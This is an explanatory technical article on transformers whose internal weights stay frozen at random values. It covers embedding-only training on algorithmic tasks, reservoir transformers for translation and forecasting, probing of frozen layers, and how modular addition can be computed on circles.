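# Transformers with frozen random internals that still solve algorithmic tasks

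## What is frozen, what is trained, and what the results could mean

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words, digits, brackets or other symbols) and predicts the next one. Large language models are transformers, and so are the much smaller networks that researchers train on a single task, such as adding two numbers. One layer of the network turns tokens into vectors, and another turns vectors back into tokens. The network's internals are the weights between those two layers, which include the attention weights and the weights of the MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons, small networks of artificial neurons). These weights start out as random numbers, and training ordinarily adjusts them along with everything else, so it is natural to assume that training built any orderly procedure later found inside the network.

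In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) tested that assumption by freezing the internals at their random starting values. They trained only the embedding, which encodes the input, and the unembedding, which reads out the answer. These transformers reached a median test accuracy of 100% on four tasks: addition modulo a prime, looking up an item in a sequence, ten-digit addition, and checking whether parentheses balance. Training added no information about addition or parentheses to the internals, so it is not obvious where the ability resides. Understanding the possible answers requires knowing what the frozen internals do to a vector that passes through them.

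### From tokens to an answer

In the lookup task that Zhong and Andreas call needle-in-a-haystack, one example input is "a 1 b 2 c 3 d 4 b". Each number belongs to the letter before it, and the last letter is the query, so the correct output is 2. The network receives this input as the integers 128, 1, 129, 2, 130, 3, 131, 4, 159. The first b is encoded as 129 and the final b as 159. Nothing in the raw input marks these as the same letter, so the network has to learn in training that they match.

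The steps below are from GPT-2, the language model OpenAI published in 2019. Phuong and Hutter (2022) give full pseudocode for them in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*.

The embedding consists of two tables. One holds a vector for each token, the other a vector for each position in the sequence, and the network adds the two:

$$h_i = E_{\text{token}}[x_i] + E_{\text{pos}}[i]$$

The 2 in the example is the fourth token, so its vector is the token table's entry for 2 plus the position table's entry for position 4. The network's width is the number of values in each such vector, here 1,024. Without the position table, the network would have little information beyond which tokens occur, and "a 1 b 2" would be hard to tell from "a 2 b 1".

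Attention then moves information between positions. The network multiplies each position's vector by three matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. To update position *i*, it takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position *j* up to and including *i*, divides by the square root of the key's length, and converts the scores into weights with a function called softmax:

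$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

The weights are positive and sum to one. Position *i* receives the weighted average of the value vectors, multiplied by one more matrix. Position *i* "attends to" position *j* when the weight on *j* is large. Later positions get no weight, which is characteristic of a decoder-only transformer. A layer can run several of these computations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own matrices.

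Suppose that, for the final b, position 4 (which holds the 2) has a score of 5 and the other eight positions have scores of 0. The softmax then gives position 4 a weight of e⁵ / (e⁵ + 8), or about 95%, so the final b receives very nearly the value vector of the 2.

The MLP comes after attention and works on each position separately, so only attention lets one token's vector influence another's. The MLP expands the vector from 1,024 entries to 4,096, applies a function called GELU that shrinks negative numbers toward zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged, and then reduces the result back to 1,024 entries. It does most of the nonlinear processing within each position.

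The network adds the output of attention, and later of the MLP, to the existing vector instead of overwriting it. This residual connection keeps a token's original embedding in the sum through every layer. Before attention and again before the MLP, the network applies layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a scale and an offset to each entry. Attention and the MLP together make one layer, and the small models here have two layers.

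At the end, the unembedding matrix *U* turns the last position's vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and the network's answer is the token with the highest probability, which should be 2 here.

### Induction heads

Two layers are enough to solve the example with an induction head, an attention mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it.

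In the first layer, each position attends to the position just before it and stores information about that position's token. The fourth position now holds "2, preceded by b". In the second layer, the final b's query matches that stored information, so it attends to the fourth position and copies the 2. A single attention layer would have trouble with this because the final b could match the earlier b but would find only a b to copy there, and the position that holds the 2 has no information yet about which letter it belongs to.

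Zhong and Andreas sketch how a transformer could carry out both steps by computing squared differences between tokens and attending to the smallest. They estimate that the hidden vectors need at most two entries per token in the vocabulary. The lookup task has a vocabulary of 256, so 512 entries would be enough, which is half the width of a 1,024-wide network. The sketch shows that suitable weights exist, but not that a random draw of weights contains them or that the embedding could make up for their absence.

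### Two training objectives

Write *E* for both embedding tables, *F* for the internals and *U* for the unembedding. Zhong and Andreas compare two procedures, which minimise the same quantity over different sets of weights:

$$\text{Full training:}\qquad \underset{E,\,F,\,U}{\arg\min}\ \sum_{x,\,n} -\log p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1 \ldots n};\, E, F, U)$$

$$\text{Embedding-only training:}\qquad \underset{E,\,U}{\arg\min}\ \sum_{x,\,n} -\log p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1 \ldots n};\, E, F, U)$$

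The quantity under the sum is the penalty for giving the correct next token a low probability. In the running example, the penalty is about 0.69 if the network gives the token 2 a probability of 50%, and about 0.01 if the probability is 99%. The two lines differ only in the letter *F* beneath the first "arg min". Full training produces the fully trained transformer, which is the comparison model, and embedding-only training produces the random transformer.

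Because *F* still appears inside the probability in the second line, the training algorithm has to trace the effect of a change in the embedding through both frozen layers to calculate how it would affect the penalty. The gradient passes through the random weights without altering them. The resulting embedding is fitted to one particular draw of *F*, and there is no reason to expect it to work with another. Training *U* alone would be reservoir computing, a different and older idea in which a fixed random network transforms the input and only a simple readout is trained.

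Attention patterns can change during training even when the query and key matrices are frozen. The attention scores depend on both the matrices and the vectors they multiply, and training can change the vectors that enter the first layer.

Zhong and Andreas argue that because *F* never changes, a model trained under the second objective can learn only mappings that *F* already implements, "up to a choice of encoding scheme". How much success shows about the random network therefore depends on what counts as an encoding. If an encoding only relabels the inputs, success means that the network could do the task all along, but it means much less if the encoding can be arbitrarily complex.

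### The setup, and how much of the model is trained

Zhong and Andreas used a standard GPT-2 implementation with two layers and a width of 1,024 for the four algorithmic tasks. They switched off weight tying, which makes the unembedding *U* a copy of the token embedding *E*, so that the two could develop independently. The attention matrices, the embedding and the unembedding start as random draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02. The MLP weights use a standard deviation of 0.02/√(2*n*), where *n* is the number of layers, which comes to 0.01. Biases start at zero, and the scales and offsets in layer normalisation start at values that leave the normalised vector unchanged.

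At these magnitudes, untrained attention is a rather even average over everything so far. A normalised vector of width 1,024 has a length of 32. Multiplying it by a random query or key matrix gives entries with a standard deviation of about 0.02 × 32 = 0.64, so the attention scores have a standard deviation of about 0.64², or 0.41. A position whose score is one standard deviation above the mean gets only about one and a half times the weight of a position at the mean. The score of 5 in the invented example is twelve standard deviations above the mean. For the final b to concentrate on a single position, the vectors that reach the frozen query and key matrices must align with them far better than arbitrary vectors would.

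Every synthetic task used the AdamW optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001. For lookup, decimal addition and parentheses, the authors trained the models for 10,000 steps on batches of 1,000 freshly generated examples, or ten million sequences in all, and tested them on a separate fixed set. Modular addition has a limited number of possible questions, so they split the full list into 95% for training and 5% for testing. They repeated each run from ten random initialisations and reported medians.

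The frozen part has 25,194,496 parameters for every task. In each layer, the four attention matrices and their biases have 4,198,400 parameters, the MLP has 8,393,728 and the two layer normalisations have 4,096. Two such layers and a final normalisation add up to exactly the published total, so the scales and offsets of layer normalisation are also frozen.

The size of the trained part varies between tasks because it depends on vocabulary size and the number of positions. The first three columns of numbers below come from Zhong and Andreas, and the last two are calculated from those three.

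| Task | Token embedding | Position embedding | Unembedding | Trained in total | Share of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 99,328 | 5,120 | 99,328 | 203,776 | 0.80% |
| Lookup (needle-in-a-haystack) | 262,144 | 102,400 | 262,144 | 626,688 | 2.43% |
| Decimal addition | 31,744 | 40,960 | 31,744 | 104,448 | 0.41% |
| Parenthesis balancing | 4,096 | 81,920 | 4,096 | 90,112 | 0.36% |

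For modular addition, then, training touches about 0.8% of the model. (The row does not quite fit the task as the paper describes it. The figure 99,328 is 97 × 1,024, which is a table for 97 tokens, while the stated modulus is 199. A table with an entry for each of 199 numbers would bring the trained share to about 1.6%.)

The trained parameters are a small share of the network's 25 million, but there are still more than 200,000 of them. Addition modulo 199 has only 199², or 39,601, possible input pairs, so the model has more than five trained parameters for each pair. The trained part can therefore hold a great deal of information about the task.

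However, these numbers are in parts of the model that limit what they can do. The token table holds one vector per token, regardless of the rest of the sequence, and the position table holds one vector per position, regardless of which token is there. The unembedding takes a weighted sum of the final vector's entries for each possible output. None of the three can respond to a combination of two tokens, so if the answer depends on *a* and *b* together, as it does in addition, the frozen layers have to combine them.

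### Three readings

When a random transformer outputs 2 for the running example and does equally well on sequences that were not in its training data, there are three possible explanations.

Training may only have selected a circuit that was already in the random weights. Zhong and Andreas take this view. They argue that the trained embeddings steer the hidden vectors into a few directions where the random internals already compute the target, and they call this process subspace selection.

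The embedding may instead encode the algorithm, while the random weights execute it. *Fixed Universal Transformers* (Liu, Andoni and Hsu, 2026) gives similar constructions, in which one fixed network can reproduce any transformer of a given class and "the embedding plays the role of a program".

Alternatively, the network may contain no algorithm. It may only have many generic features, which are random mixtures of the input, that the trained layers combine into correct answers. Simple readouts do the same when they classify images from the output of untrained convolutional networks.

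## Reservoir transformers: random layers between trained ones

Reservoir computing trains only a readout on top of a fixed random network, called the reservoir. Its roots go back to the 1960s, when researchers built perceptrons with fixed lower layers. The best-known forms are Herbert Jaeger's echo state network (2001) and the liquid state machine of Wolfgang Maass and colleagues (2002).

An echo state network reads a sequence one input at a time and keeps a state vector. Bendi-Ouis and Hinaut (2025), in *Echo State Transformer*, write its update as

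$$s_t = (1-\alpha)\,s_{t-1} + \alpha\, f(W_{\text{in}}\,u_t + W s_{t-1})$$

Here *u* is the input, *s* is the state, and *f* is a nonlinear function, usually tanh. The leak rate α sets how quickly new input replaces the old state. Both matrices are random and fixed. Training fits only one more matrix, which maps the state to the answer, and ordinary linear regression is enough to fit it. Liquid state machines use spiking neurons instead.

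Designers usually scale *W* so that its spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1, which makes the influence of old inputs fade. If *W* shrinks every vector to at most 90% of its length and α is 1, a disturbance to the state falls below 1% of its original size within 44 steps.

### What two classical theorems explain

Shen, Baevski and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to transformers in *Reservoir Transformers* by placing frozen random layers among trained ones. They cite two mathematical results to explain why random layers need not hurt performance.

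Cover's theorem, from 1965, gives the fraction of all possible two-class labellings of *N* points that a flat boundary can achieve, provided that the points do not line up in special ways:

$$P(N,d) = \frac{1}{2^{N-1}}\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

The number *d* counts the coordinates of each point, plus one if the boundary need not pass through the origin. The four corners of a square have 16 possible labellings, and with *d* = 3 the formula gives 14 of them. In the other two, opposite corners share a label and adjacent corners differ, which is the pattern of addition modulo 2. With a third coordinate equal to the product of the first two, a plane can separate each of the 16 labellings. A nonlinear expansion into more dimensions therefore makes a simple readout more powerful, even if nobody designed the expansion for the task.

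By the same formula, exactly half of the labellings are separable at *N* = 2*d*, and for large *d* the fraction drops to nearly zero soon after. A readout from 1,024 entries can therefore fit most arbitrary labellings of up to about 2,048 points, but the modular addition task of Zhong and Andreas has 39,601 inputs. Well above 2*d* points, a readout can succeed only if the features suit the task, and Cover's theorem gives no reason to expect that of random features. The theorem also applies only to the points being fitted, so a readout that fits them may still fail on new ones.

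By the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, a random linear projection into enough dimensions keeps all the distances among *n* points nearly unchanged, and the number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of *n*. A random projection is therefore unlikely to merge distinct inputs. However, a layer that only preserved distances would give the next layer little that it didn't already have.

Neither result fits a reservoir transformer exactly. A transformer layer's output has the same width as its input, so the expansion in Cover's theorem happens only inside the layer. Both theorems also apply to fixed sets of points, but the vectors entering a frozen layer change as the layers before it are trained.

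### The design

Shen and colleagues worked mainly on machine translation. Their models have an encoder, which processes the source sentence and lets every position attend to every other, and a decoder of one or two layers, which generates the translation. The reservoir layers are all in the encoder and alternate with trained layers, starting from the middle. If L is a trained layer and R is a reservoir layer, a seven-layer encoder with two reservoirs is LLRLRLL, and one with three is LRLRLRL. This arrangement did better than grouping the frozen layers at the bottom, middle or top. Adding more reservoirs brought diminishing returns.

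In a full-layer reservoir, both the attention and the MLP are random. An MLP-only reservoir has no attention, so it processes each position separately. Frozen recurrent and convolutional layers gave less consistent results. Because of the residual connection, the next trained layer receives the original vector plus a random function of it.

"Reservoir Transformers" uses orthogonal initialisation for the frozen weights. Multiplying by a square orthogonal matrix preserves all lengths and angles, so this kind of random matrix is the least likely to destroy information, although the nonlinear functions between the matrices still can.

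As in embedding-only training, the gradient still has to pass back through the frozen layers, so freezing saves only the work of updating their weights. To weigh speed against quality, Shen and colleagues introduced the area under the convergence curve, or AUCC:

$$\text{AUCC} = \int_0^{\hat T} g(t)\,dt$$

where *g*(*t*) is the validation score after *t* hours of training and the window $\hat T$ is long enough for every model to converge. The measure favours speed quite strongly. Suppose that one model holds a score of 34 from the end of the first hour and another holds 35 from the end of the second. Over a four-hour window, and ignoring what they earn earlier, the first collects 102 and the second only 70, although the second ends up better. The authors therefore also reported the best score that each model reached.

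### Translation results

The two data sets were IWSLT German–English, with about 129,000 training sentence pairs, and WMT English–German, with 4.5 million. BLEU measures the overlap between a translation and human reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives the best validation BLEU that Shen and colleagues report, averaged over three runs. The reservoir models' layer totals include two frozen layers on IWSLT and four on WMT.

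| Data set | Encoder layers | All trained | Full-layer reservoirs | MLP-only reservoirs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IWSLT | 6 | 34.52 | 34.37 | 34.43 |
| IWSLT | 8 | 34.59 | 34.80 | 34.56 |
| IWSLT | 10 | 34.56 | 34.70 | 34.66 |
| IWSLT | 12 | 34.29 | 34.78 | 34.76 |
| WMT | 12 | 24.46 | 24.26 | 24.42 |
| WMT | 16 | 24.52 | 24.50 | 24.65 |
| WMT | 24 | 24.69 | 25.11 | 24.93 |
| WMT | 32 | 24.83 | 24.66 | 24.98 |

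These translation scores are outdated, so only the comparison between columns still matters. Freezing a few layers barely lowered the scores and sometimes raised them. The gains are small and depend on depth. On WMT, full-layer reservoirs beat the fully trained model at only one of the four depths.

On IWSLT, part of the gain may come from a weak comparison model. Its score falls at 12 layers, which suggests that the data set is too small to train that many layers well. If so, freezing two of them would help by limiting how much of the model is trained, regardless of what the random layers compute.

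Comparing models with the same number of trained layers is more informative. On IWSLT, an eight-layer encoder with two full-layer reservoirs, and therefore six trained layers, scored 34.80 BLEU, while an encoder with six trained layers alone scored 34.52. Adding random layers improved the score by about 0.3 BLEU, so the trained layers were probably making some use of them. On WMT, the difference between a 16-layer encoder with four frozen layers and a 12-layer encoder with none was only 0.04 BLEU, which is within the variation between runs.

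MLP-only reservoirs reduced training time the most. With 24 layers on WMT, the model reached its best score in 12.62 hours, against 17.61 for the fully trained model, a saving of about 28% (the paper's table implies 29% and its text gives 27%). The standard deviation across the three runs was 1.5 hours, however. MLP-only layers also need less computation simply because they contain no attention.

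*Reservoir Transformers* describes it as surprising that reservoirs without attention seemed to work best, and infers that attention "should be learned if present". The table supports this only weakly. MLP-only reservoirs score higher than full-layer reservoirs in four of the eight rows and lower in the other four. An MLP-only reservoir also has no attention at all, so the comparison doesn't test whether trained attention would have done better in the same place.

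On enwik8, a data set of Wikipedia text, the reservoir models predicted characters better at every depth except 64 layers, where the ordinary transformer was best. Shen and colleagues also trained versions of RoBERTa, an encoder that learns by filling in masked words. Reservoirs made little difference to performance on this training task, but after fine-tuning, the reservoir versions did better at every depth on both a sentiment task and a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another.

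### What probes find in frozen layers

The RoBERTa models also produced the most direct evidence about where a partly random network keeps its abilities. Shen and colleagues used probing, which trains a separate small classifier to predict a property of a sentence from a layer's hidden vectors. They tested nine properties, from the sentence's length to the tense of its main verb. Both models had 12 layers, and layers 3, 5, 7 and 9 were frozen in the reservoir version.

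Those four frozen layers scored higher than the same layers of the fully trained model in 33 of 36 comparisons, tied in one and scored lower in two. The authors concluded that "even completely random and frozen layers can represent linguistic phenomena".

The scores of the layers in between are more informative. The top-constituent probe predicts the sequence of phrases at the top of a sentence's syntax tree, and the word-order probe detects whether two adjacent words are swapped.

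| Layer | Top constituents, fully trained | Top constituents, with reservoirs | Word order, fully trained | Word order, with reservoirs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.38 | 61.41 | 50.12 | 60.64 |
| 3 (frozen in the reservoir model) | 54.41 | 67.36 | 50.02 | 75.64 |
| 4 | 50.06 | 55.19 | 69.76 | 73.41 |
| 5 (frozen in the reservoir model) | 44.76 | 68.65 | 74.82 | 82.25 |
| 6 | 39.30 | 52.70 | 78.80 | 79.21 |
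| 7 (frozen in the reservoir model) | 40.70 | 70.43 | 78.98 | 84.12 |
| 8 | 25.19 | 48.44 | 77.42 | 79.12 |
| 9 (frozen in the reservoir model) | 58.42 | 69.53 | 85.55 | 85.55 |
| 10 | 41.01 | 29.20 | 83.56 | 78.57 |

Layer 3 of the reservoir model applies a fixed random function to the output of layer 2. If two sentences produced identical vectors at every position after layer 2, they would also produce identical vectors after layer 3. Any difference between sentences that a probe detects at layer 3 must therefore already exist at layer 2, even though the probe's score is lower there. The random layer can make that information easier to read, for example by mixing positions so that one vector reflects more of the sentence. It cannot add knowledge of English, because its weights were never trained.

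The trained layers also behave differently in the reservoir model. On word order, its layer 2 scores 60.64 even though no frozen layer comes before it, while layer 2 of the fully trained model is at chance. The gradient reaches layer 2 through the frozen layers above it, so training can adapt its output to them. By layer 12 the reservoir model has lost this advantage. The two models score 64.38 and 64.19 on top constituents, and the fully trained model is ahead on word order.

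*What Should We Freeze?* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, makes the same point about frozen parts in general. Freezing protects a computation only if none of the weights that feed into it, directly or indirectly, are still being trained. Otherwise, updates to those weights can change the frozen part's inputs, so fixed weights alone do not preserve its performance. Every reservoir layer in these models receives input from trained layers.

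The high probe scores are therefore compatible with both subspace selection and generic random features. Replacing the frozen weights with a new random draw after training could distinguish the two. If performance hardly changed, the trained layers would not be relying on any particular circuit in the original frozen weights.

### Backskipping

Shen and colleagues also tried training without sending gradients through the reservoirs, which they call backskipping. The layer below a reservoir samples an estimate of the gradient it would normally receive. It learns to do this by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on the gradients at the trained layer just above the reservoir. Training uses the true gradients during a warm-up period. After that, the probability of using them shrinks by 1% at every step until only the estimates are used.

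On IWSLT, an eight-layer model with two frozen layers reached a validation BLEU of 34.75 with backskipping and 34.80 with true gradients, while the fully trained model reached 34.59. An epoch took about 120 seconds with backskipping, 134 with true gradients and 142 for the fully trained model. The paper describes these experiments as preliminary.

Good results with approximate gradients suggest that the layers below the reservoir did not have to fit its exact weights very closely, at least after the warm-up. A loose fit would be easier to tolerate here than in a random transformer, because the trained layers above a reservoir can correct for what it does, whereas in embedding-only training only the unembedding comes after the frozen layers.

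### Later reservoir transformers

*Frozen in Time* (Singh, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) applies the alternating design to forecasting with a model called FreezeTST. The model builds on PatchTST, a transformer that cuts a time series into short overlapping pieces and treats each piece as a token. The main version has three encoder layers, with the middle one frozen. Its errors are close to PatchTST's on most of the seven standard data sets. The main text reports a statistically significant difference on several of them, but the smallest p-value in the appendix's test is 0.33, so the test found no reliable difference in either direction.

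Singh and colleagues tested a more extreme version, closer to classical reservoir computing, in which they froze all five encoder layers and trained only the prediction head. On hourly readings from electrical equipment, the mean squared error for forecasts 96 steps ahead was 0.378, compared with 0.376 when every layer was trained. At 720 steps, the frozen model had the lower error, 0.440 compared with 0.462.

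It is hard to tell how much the random layers contributed. DLinear, a simple linear model, has an error of 0.375 at 96 steps, so that task needs hardly any nonlinear computation. The residual connections also carry much of the original input past the frozen layers to the trained head, which could then act as a linear forecaster. This explanation is less convincing at 720 steps, where DLinear's error rises to 0.472. The random features may help at that length, or the benefit may come from how PatchTST prepares the data.

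Singh and colleagues also derive a formula for how long a reservoir retains its inputs, but it applies to a recurrent state like the one in an echo state network, and the main FreezeTST model has no such state. A version they tested with a recurrent state had a slightly lower error at 96 steps, 0.371, but it used a longer stretch of past data, and each epoch took about three minutes instead of seven seconds.

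Other recent hybrids use the reservoir mainly as a memory. In the Echo State Transformer, attention works over a fixed set of reservoir units instead of all earlier tokens, so the computation per step does not grow with sequence length. Training adjusts the reservoirs' leak rates and spectral radii, so they are not wholly fixed. Bendi-Ouis and Hinaut tested the model on 69 time-series tasks. It came first in classification and, by a hundredth of a point, in anomaly detection, but its average error of 0.774 in long-term forecasting was the worst of the models compared.

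*The Reservoir Attention Network* (2026) adds a fixed random reservoir to a pretrained transformer so that information can persist from one pass through the model to the next. Training adjusts the reservoir's readout and lightly changes the upper layers. The design relies mainly on the pretrained model because random reservoirs vary in quality from one draw to another. *Reservoir Computing as a Language Model* (2025) compared reservoirs and transformers more directly, on Shakespeare's text, and found that transformers predicted characters better than reservoirs with a linear readout. Adding attention to the readout brought the reservoirs close to the transformers.

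Training some parts of a network does not always compensate for leaving the rest random. *3D Cell Morphology--Clinical Text Contrastive Learning with Voxel Swin Transformer* (2026) describes an attempt to match three-dimensional images of cells with text. The image encoder started from random weights, and training adjusted only the LoRA adapters (small low-rank corrections) on its attention matrices. The training loss fell from 1.83 to 1.16, but performance on every downstream test stayed at chance. The encoder gave almost the same vector to very different structures, with cosine similarities between 0.93 and 0.99. The frozen parts included the convolution that first encodes the image, which has the same role as the embedding in a language transformer.

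## Modular addition with only the embeddings trained

Unlike a reservoir transformer, a random transformer has no trained layers between its embedding and unembedding. Modular addition is a good task for studying how it works, because researchers know in some detail how fully trained networks solve it.

Modular addition wraps around to zero when the sum reaches the modulus, as hours do on a clock. Zhong and Andreas used a modulus of 199, so 150 + 60 gives 11. The network receives two tokens, *a* and *b*, and must output their sum modulo 199. The tokens are arbitrary labels, so nothing in the input indicates that 7 comes after 6. The 95:5 split left about 37,620 ordered pairs for training and 1,980 for testing. Training ran for 5,000 passes through the training pairs, or roughly 50,000 updates.

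At a width of 1,024, the random transformer, a fully trained transformer and a fully trained LSTM (an older, recurrent type of network) all reached a median test accuracy of 100%. At a width of 16, the random transformer scored only 1.3% (guessing would give 0.5%), while the fully trained transformer scored 97.2%.

About 95% of the test pairs also appear in the training set with the two numbers swapped, which doesn't change their sum. A network that memorised its training pairs and ignored their order would therefore score about 95% without having learned to add. The random transformer scored higher, but the stronger evidence that it learned more than a list of answers comes from experiments in which Zhong and Andreas trained even less of the model.

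### Training one end of the network at a time

| Trained part (width 1,024) | Training pairs correct | Test pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unembedding only | 47.9% | 0.4% |
| Token and position embeddings only | 68.3% | 1.2% |
| Token embedding and unembedding | 100.0% | 100.0% |

When only the unembedding is trained, as in reservoir computing, the model fits about 18,000 of the training pairs but does no better than guessing on the test pairs. It has not even learned that the order of the two numbers doesn't matter. If it had, it could have got about 45% on the test by reusing the answers it memorised for the same numbers in the opposite order.

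A random embedding gives every number an unrelated vector, so two inputs resemble each other only if they share a number. In modular addition, the 199 pairs with a given first number all have different sums, as do the 199 pairs with a given second number. A test pair therefore never has the same answer as a training pair with the same first or second number, and a readout that generalises from similar inputs will tend to favour wrong answers.

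*Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) describes the reverse experiment, which froze the embedding and trained the rest of a network on modular addition. The embedding stayed unstructured, which suppressed grokking, the abrupt change from memorising to generalising that often occurs late in training on this task.

Training only the embeddings fits more of the training pairs but still hardly generalises. This is probably because the frozen unembedding assigns each of the 199 answers its own random direction, and random directions in a 1,024-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. The internals would have to send each sum to the right direction with no pattern linking the direction for 11 to the direction for 12, so a simple geometric rule for addition would be of little use.

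When the token embedding and the unembedding are both trained, accuracy reaches 100% on both sets, even if the position embeddings stay random. The position embeddings matter little because every input has the same two positions and the order of the numbers does not affect the answer.

Learning to add therefore required a suitable encoding of the numbers at both the input and output of the network. Fully trained networks also have such an encoding, and *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) reports that their embeddings and last-layer weights are both regularly arranged in a circle.

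### Adding numbers on a circle

Zhong and Andreas also found a circle in the random transformer's embedding when they plotted the 199 token vectors along two of their principal components, the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. (The plot's colour scale extends past 180, which supports the stated modulus of 199.) The ten largest principal components account for 72.9% of the variance in the random transformer's embedding, compared with 42.0% in the fully trained one. Zhong and Andreas attribute this concentration to subspace selection.

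To see why a circle helps, let *p* be the modulus and choose a whole number *k*, called the frequency. Place each number *a* at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/*p*:

$$E_a = (\cos wa,\ \sin wa)$$

With *k* = 1, the numbers go around the circle once in their usual order. With *k* = 2, neighbouring numbers are twice as far apart and the sequence goes around twice. In both cases, adding *p* to a number leads back to the same point, so the encoding wraps around just as addition modulo *p* does.

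Adding the vectors for *a* and *b* gives

$$E_a + E_b = 2\cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The result has length 2|cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)|. Its angle is *w*(*a*+*b*)/2, which is half the angle of the answer, or exactly the opposite direction if the cosine is negative. The network still has to double this angle, and it can do so by squaring. If *x* and *y* are the two coordinates of the sum, then

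$$x^2 - y^2 = 4\cos^2\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\cos w(a+b), \qquad 2xy = 4\cos^2\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\sin w(a+b)$$

Squaring also removes the ambiguity about direction, because (*x*, *y*) and (−*x*, −*y*) give the same values.

The unembedding completes the calculation. If its weights for a possible answer *c* are (cos *wc*, sin *wc*), the score for *c* is

$$\text{score}(c) = 4\cos^2\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\cos w(a+b-c)$$

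For a prime modulus, the last cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when *c* is the correct sum. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) gives explicit weights for a two-layer network that squares its hidden values and solves the task with 100% accuracy. The squaring is the only nonlinear step after the embedding.

### Why one circle is not enough

The factor in front of the score does not affect which answer scores highest, only by how much. If *a* and *b* are directly opposite each other on the circle, their vectors cancel and every possible answer scores zero. On a 12-hour clock, this happens for 1 and 7, and also for 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10.

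With an odd modulus, no two vectors are exactly opposite, but some pairs are close. For example, when computing 5 + 1 = 6 modulo 7 with *k* = 1, the two vectors add up to (0.401, −0.193), whose length is only 0.445. Squaring gives (0.124, −0.155), at an angle of about 309°, which is the correct angle for 6. The table shows the scores for this frequency, for *k* = 2, and for the two combined.

| Possible answer | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | Combined |
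|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (correct) | 0.198 | 3.247 | 3.445 |
| 5 or 0 | 0.123 | −0.723 | −0.599 |
| 4 or 1 | −0.044 | −2.925 | −2.970 |
| 3 or 2 | −0.178 | 2.024 | 1.846 |

With *k* = 1 alone, the correct answer's margin is only 0.075, so a small error anywhere in the network could change the result. At *k* = 2, the numbers 5 and 1 are close together on the circle, and the margin with both values of *k* combined is 1.599, about 21 times as large.

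The problem is worse with a modulus of 199. On a single circle, the factor is about 16,000 times smaller for the least favourable pairs than for two equal numbers. Even at the largest factor, the correct answer scores 0.05% more than the wrong answers closest to it, because neighbouring points are less than two degrees apart. Another frequency puts different numbers next to each other, so wrong answers that score well at one frequency usually score badly at another.

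*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), an earlier paper by Zhong, Liu, Andreas and a fourth author, measured this effect in a fully trained network. It used a modulus of 59 and removed everything from the embedding except selected circles. With one circle, the network answered 32.8% of all pairs correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain differences between *a* and *b*. It answered 91.4% correctly with three circles and every pair correctly with all six.

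*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) compares this use of several frequencies to the Chinese remainder theorem, under which a number can be identified from its remainders after division by several other numbers. Each group of neurons narrows down the answer only roughly, but the groups together identify it.

In principle, a narrow network could do this. Zhong and Andreas estimate that three circles are enough, which would take up six entries of each hidden vector. The random transformer of width 16 had more than twice that many entries and still failed, so the problem was probably what its frozen weights computed.

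### What the frozen layers have to supply

The embedding can put the numbers on circles. The frozen layers then have to add the two input vectors and double the angle of the sum, and the unembedding can compare the result with each possible answer.

The addition needs almost no training. Untrained attention averages fairly evenly, so the second position receives roughly half the sum of the two value vectors. The random matrices rotate and stretch the plane that contains a circle, but at a width of 1,024 they distort it only slightly.

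For the doubling, it helps to look at how trained networks do it. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied transformers with constant attention that use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each hidden neuron responds most strongly when the sum of the two vectors points in a particular direction, given by an angle φ. Across the 512 neurons of their main model, these angles were spread roughly evenly around the circle. The output weights followed twice the angle, 2φ. With enough neurons, the sum of their contributions approximates an integral:

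$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w}{2}(a+b)+\varphi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos w(a+b-c)$$

The right-hand side is the score the network needs, apart from the factor that depends on *a* − *b*. The neurons don't have to be carefully chosen, as long as their angles cover the circle.

A neuron with random weights α and β computes α*x* + β*y*, which is largest when (*x*, *y*) points in the same direction as (α, β). If both weights come from the same Gaussian distribution, every direction is equally likely, so the directions of the 4,096 neurons in a frozen MLP cover the circle densely without training.

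Random weights do not provide the matching output weights, so the unembedding has to make up for them. The GELU function in Zhong and Andreas's models makes this easier to analyse, because for small inputs it is close to a simple quadratic:

$$\text{GELU}(z) \approx \frac{z}{2} + 0.4\,z^2$$

With the stated initialisation, the inputs to the GELU are typically about 0.01 × 32 = 0.32 in size, well within the range where this approximation holds. The frozen MLP therefore computes thousands of random mixtures of its inputs and squares each one. An input made of three circles has six coordinates, which give 21 different products of two coordinates (counting squares). Even after random mixing, these 21 products can be recovered from an output vector with 1,024 entries, so the unembedding can pick out the combinations that represent the doubled angles.

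The same reasoning suggests why a width of 16 is too small. The final vector has only 16 entries, too few to keep 21 randomly mixed products apart. Full training can avoid this by adjusting the MLP to compute only the necessary products.

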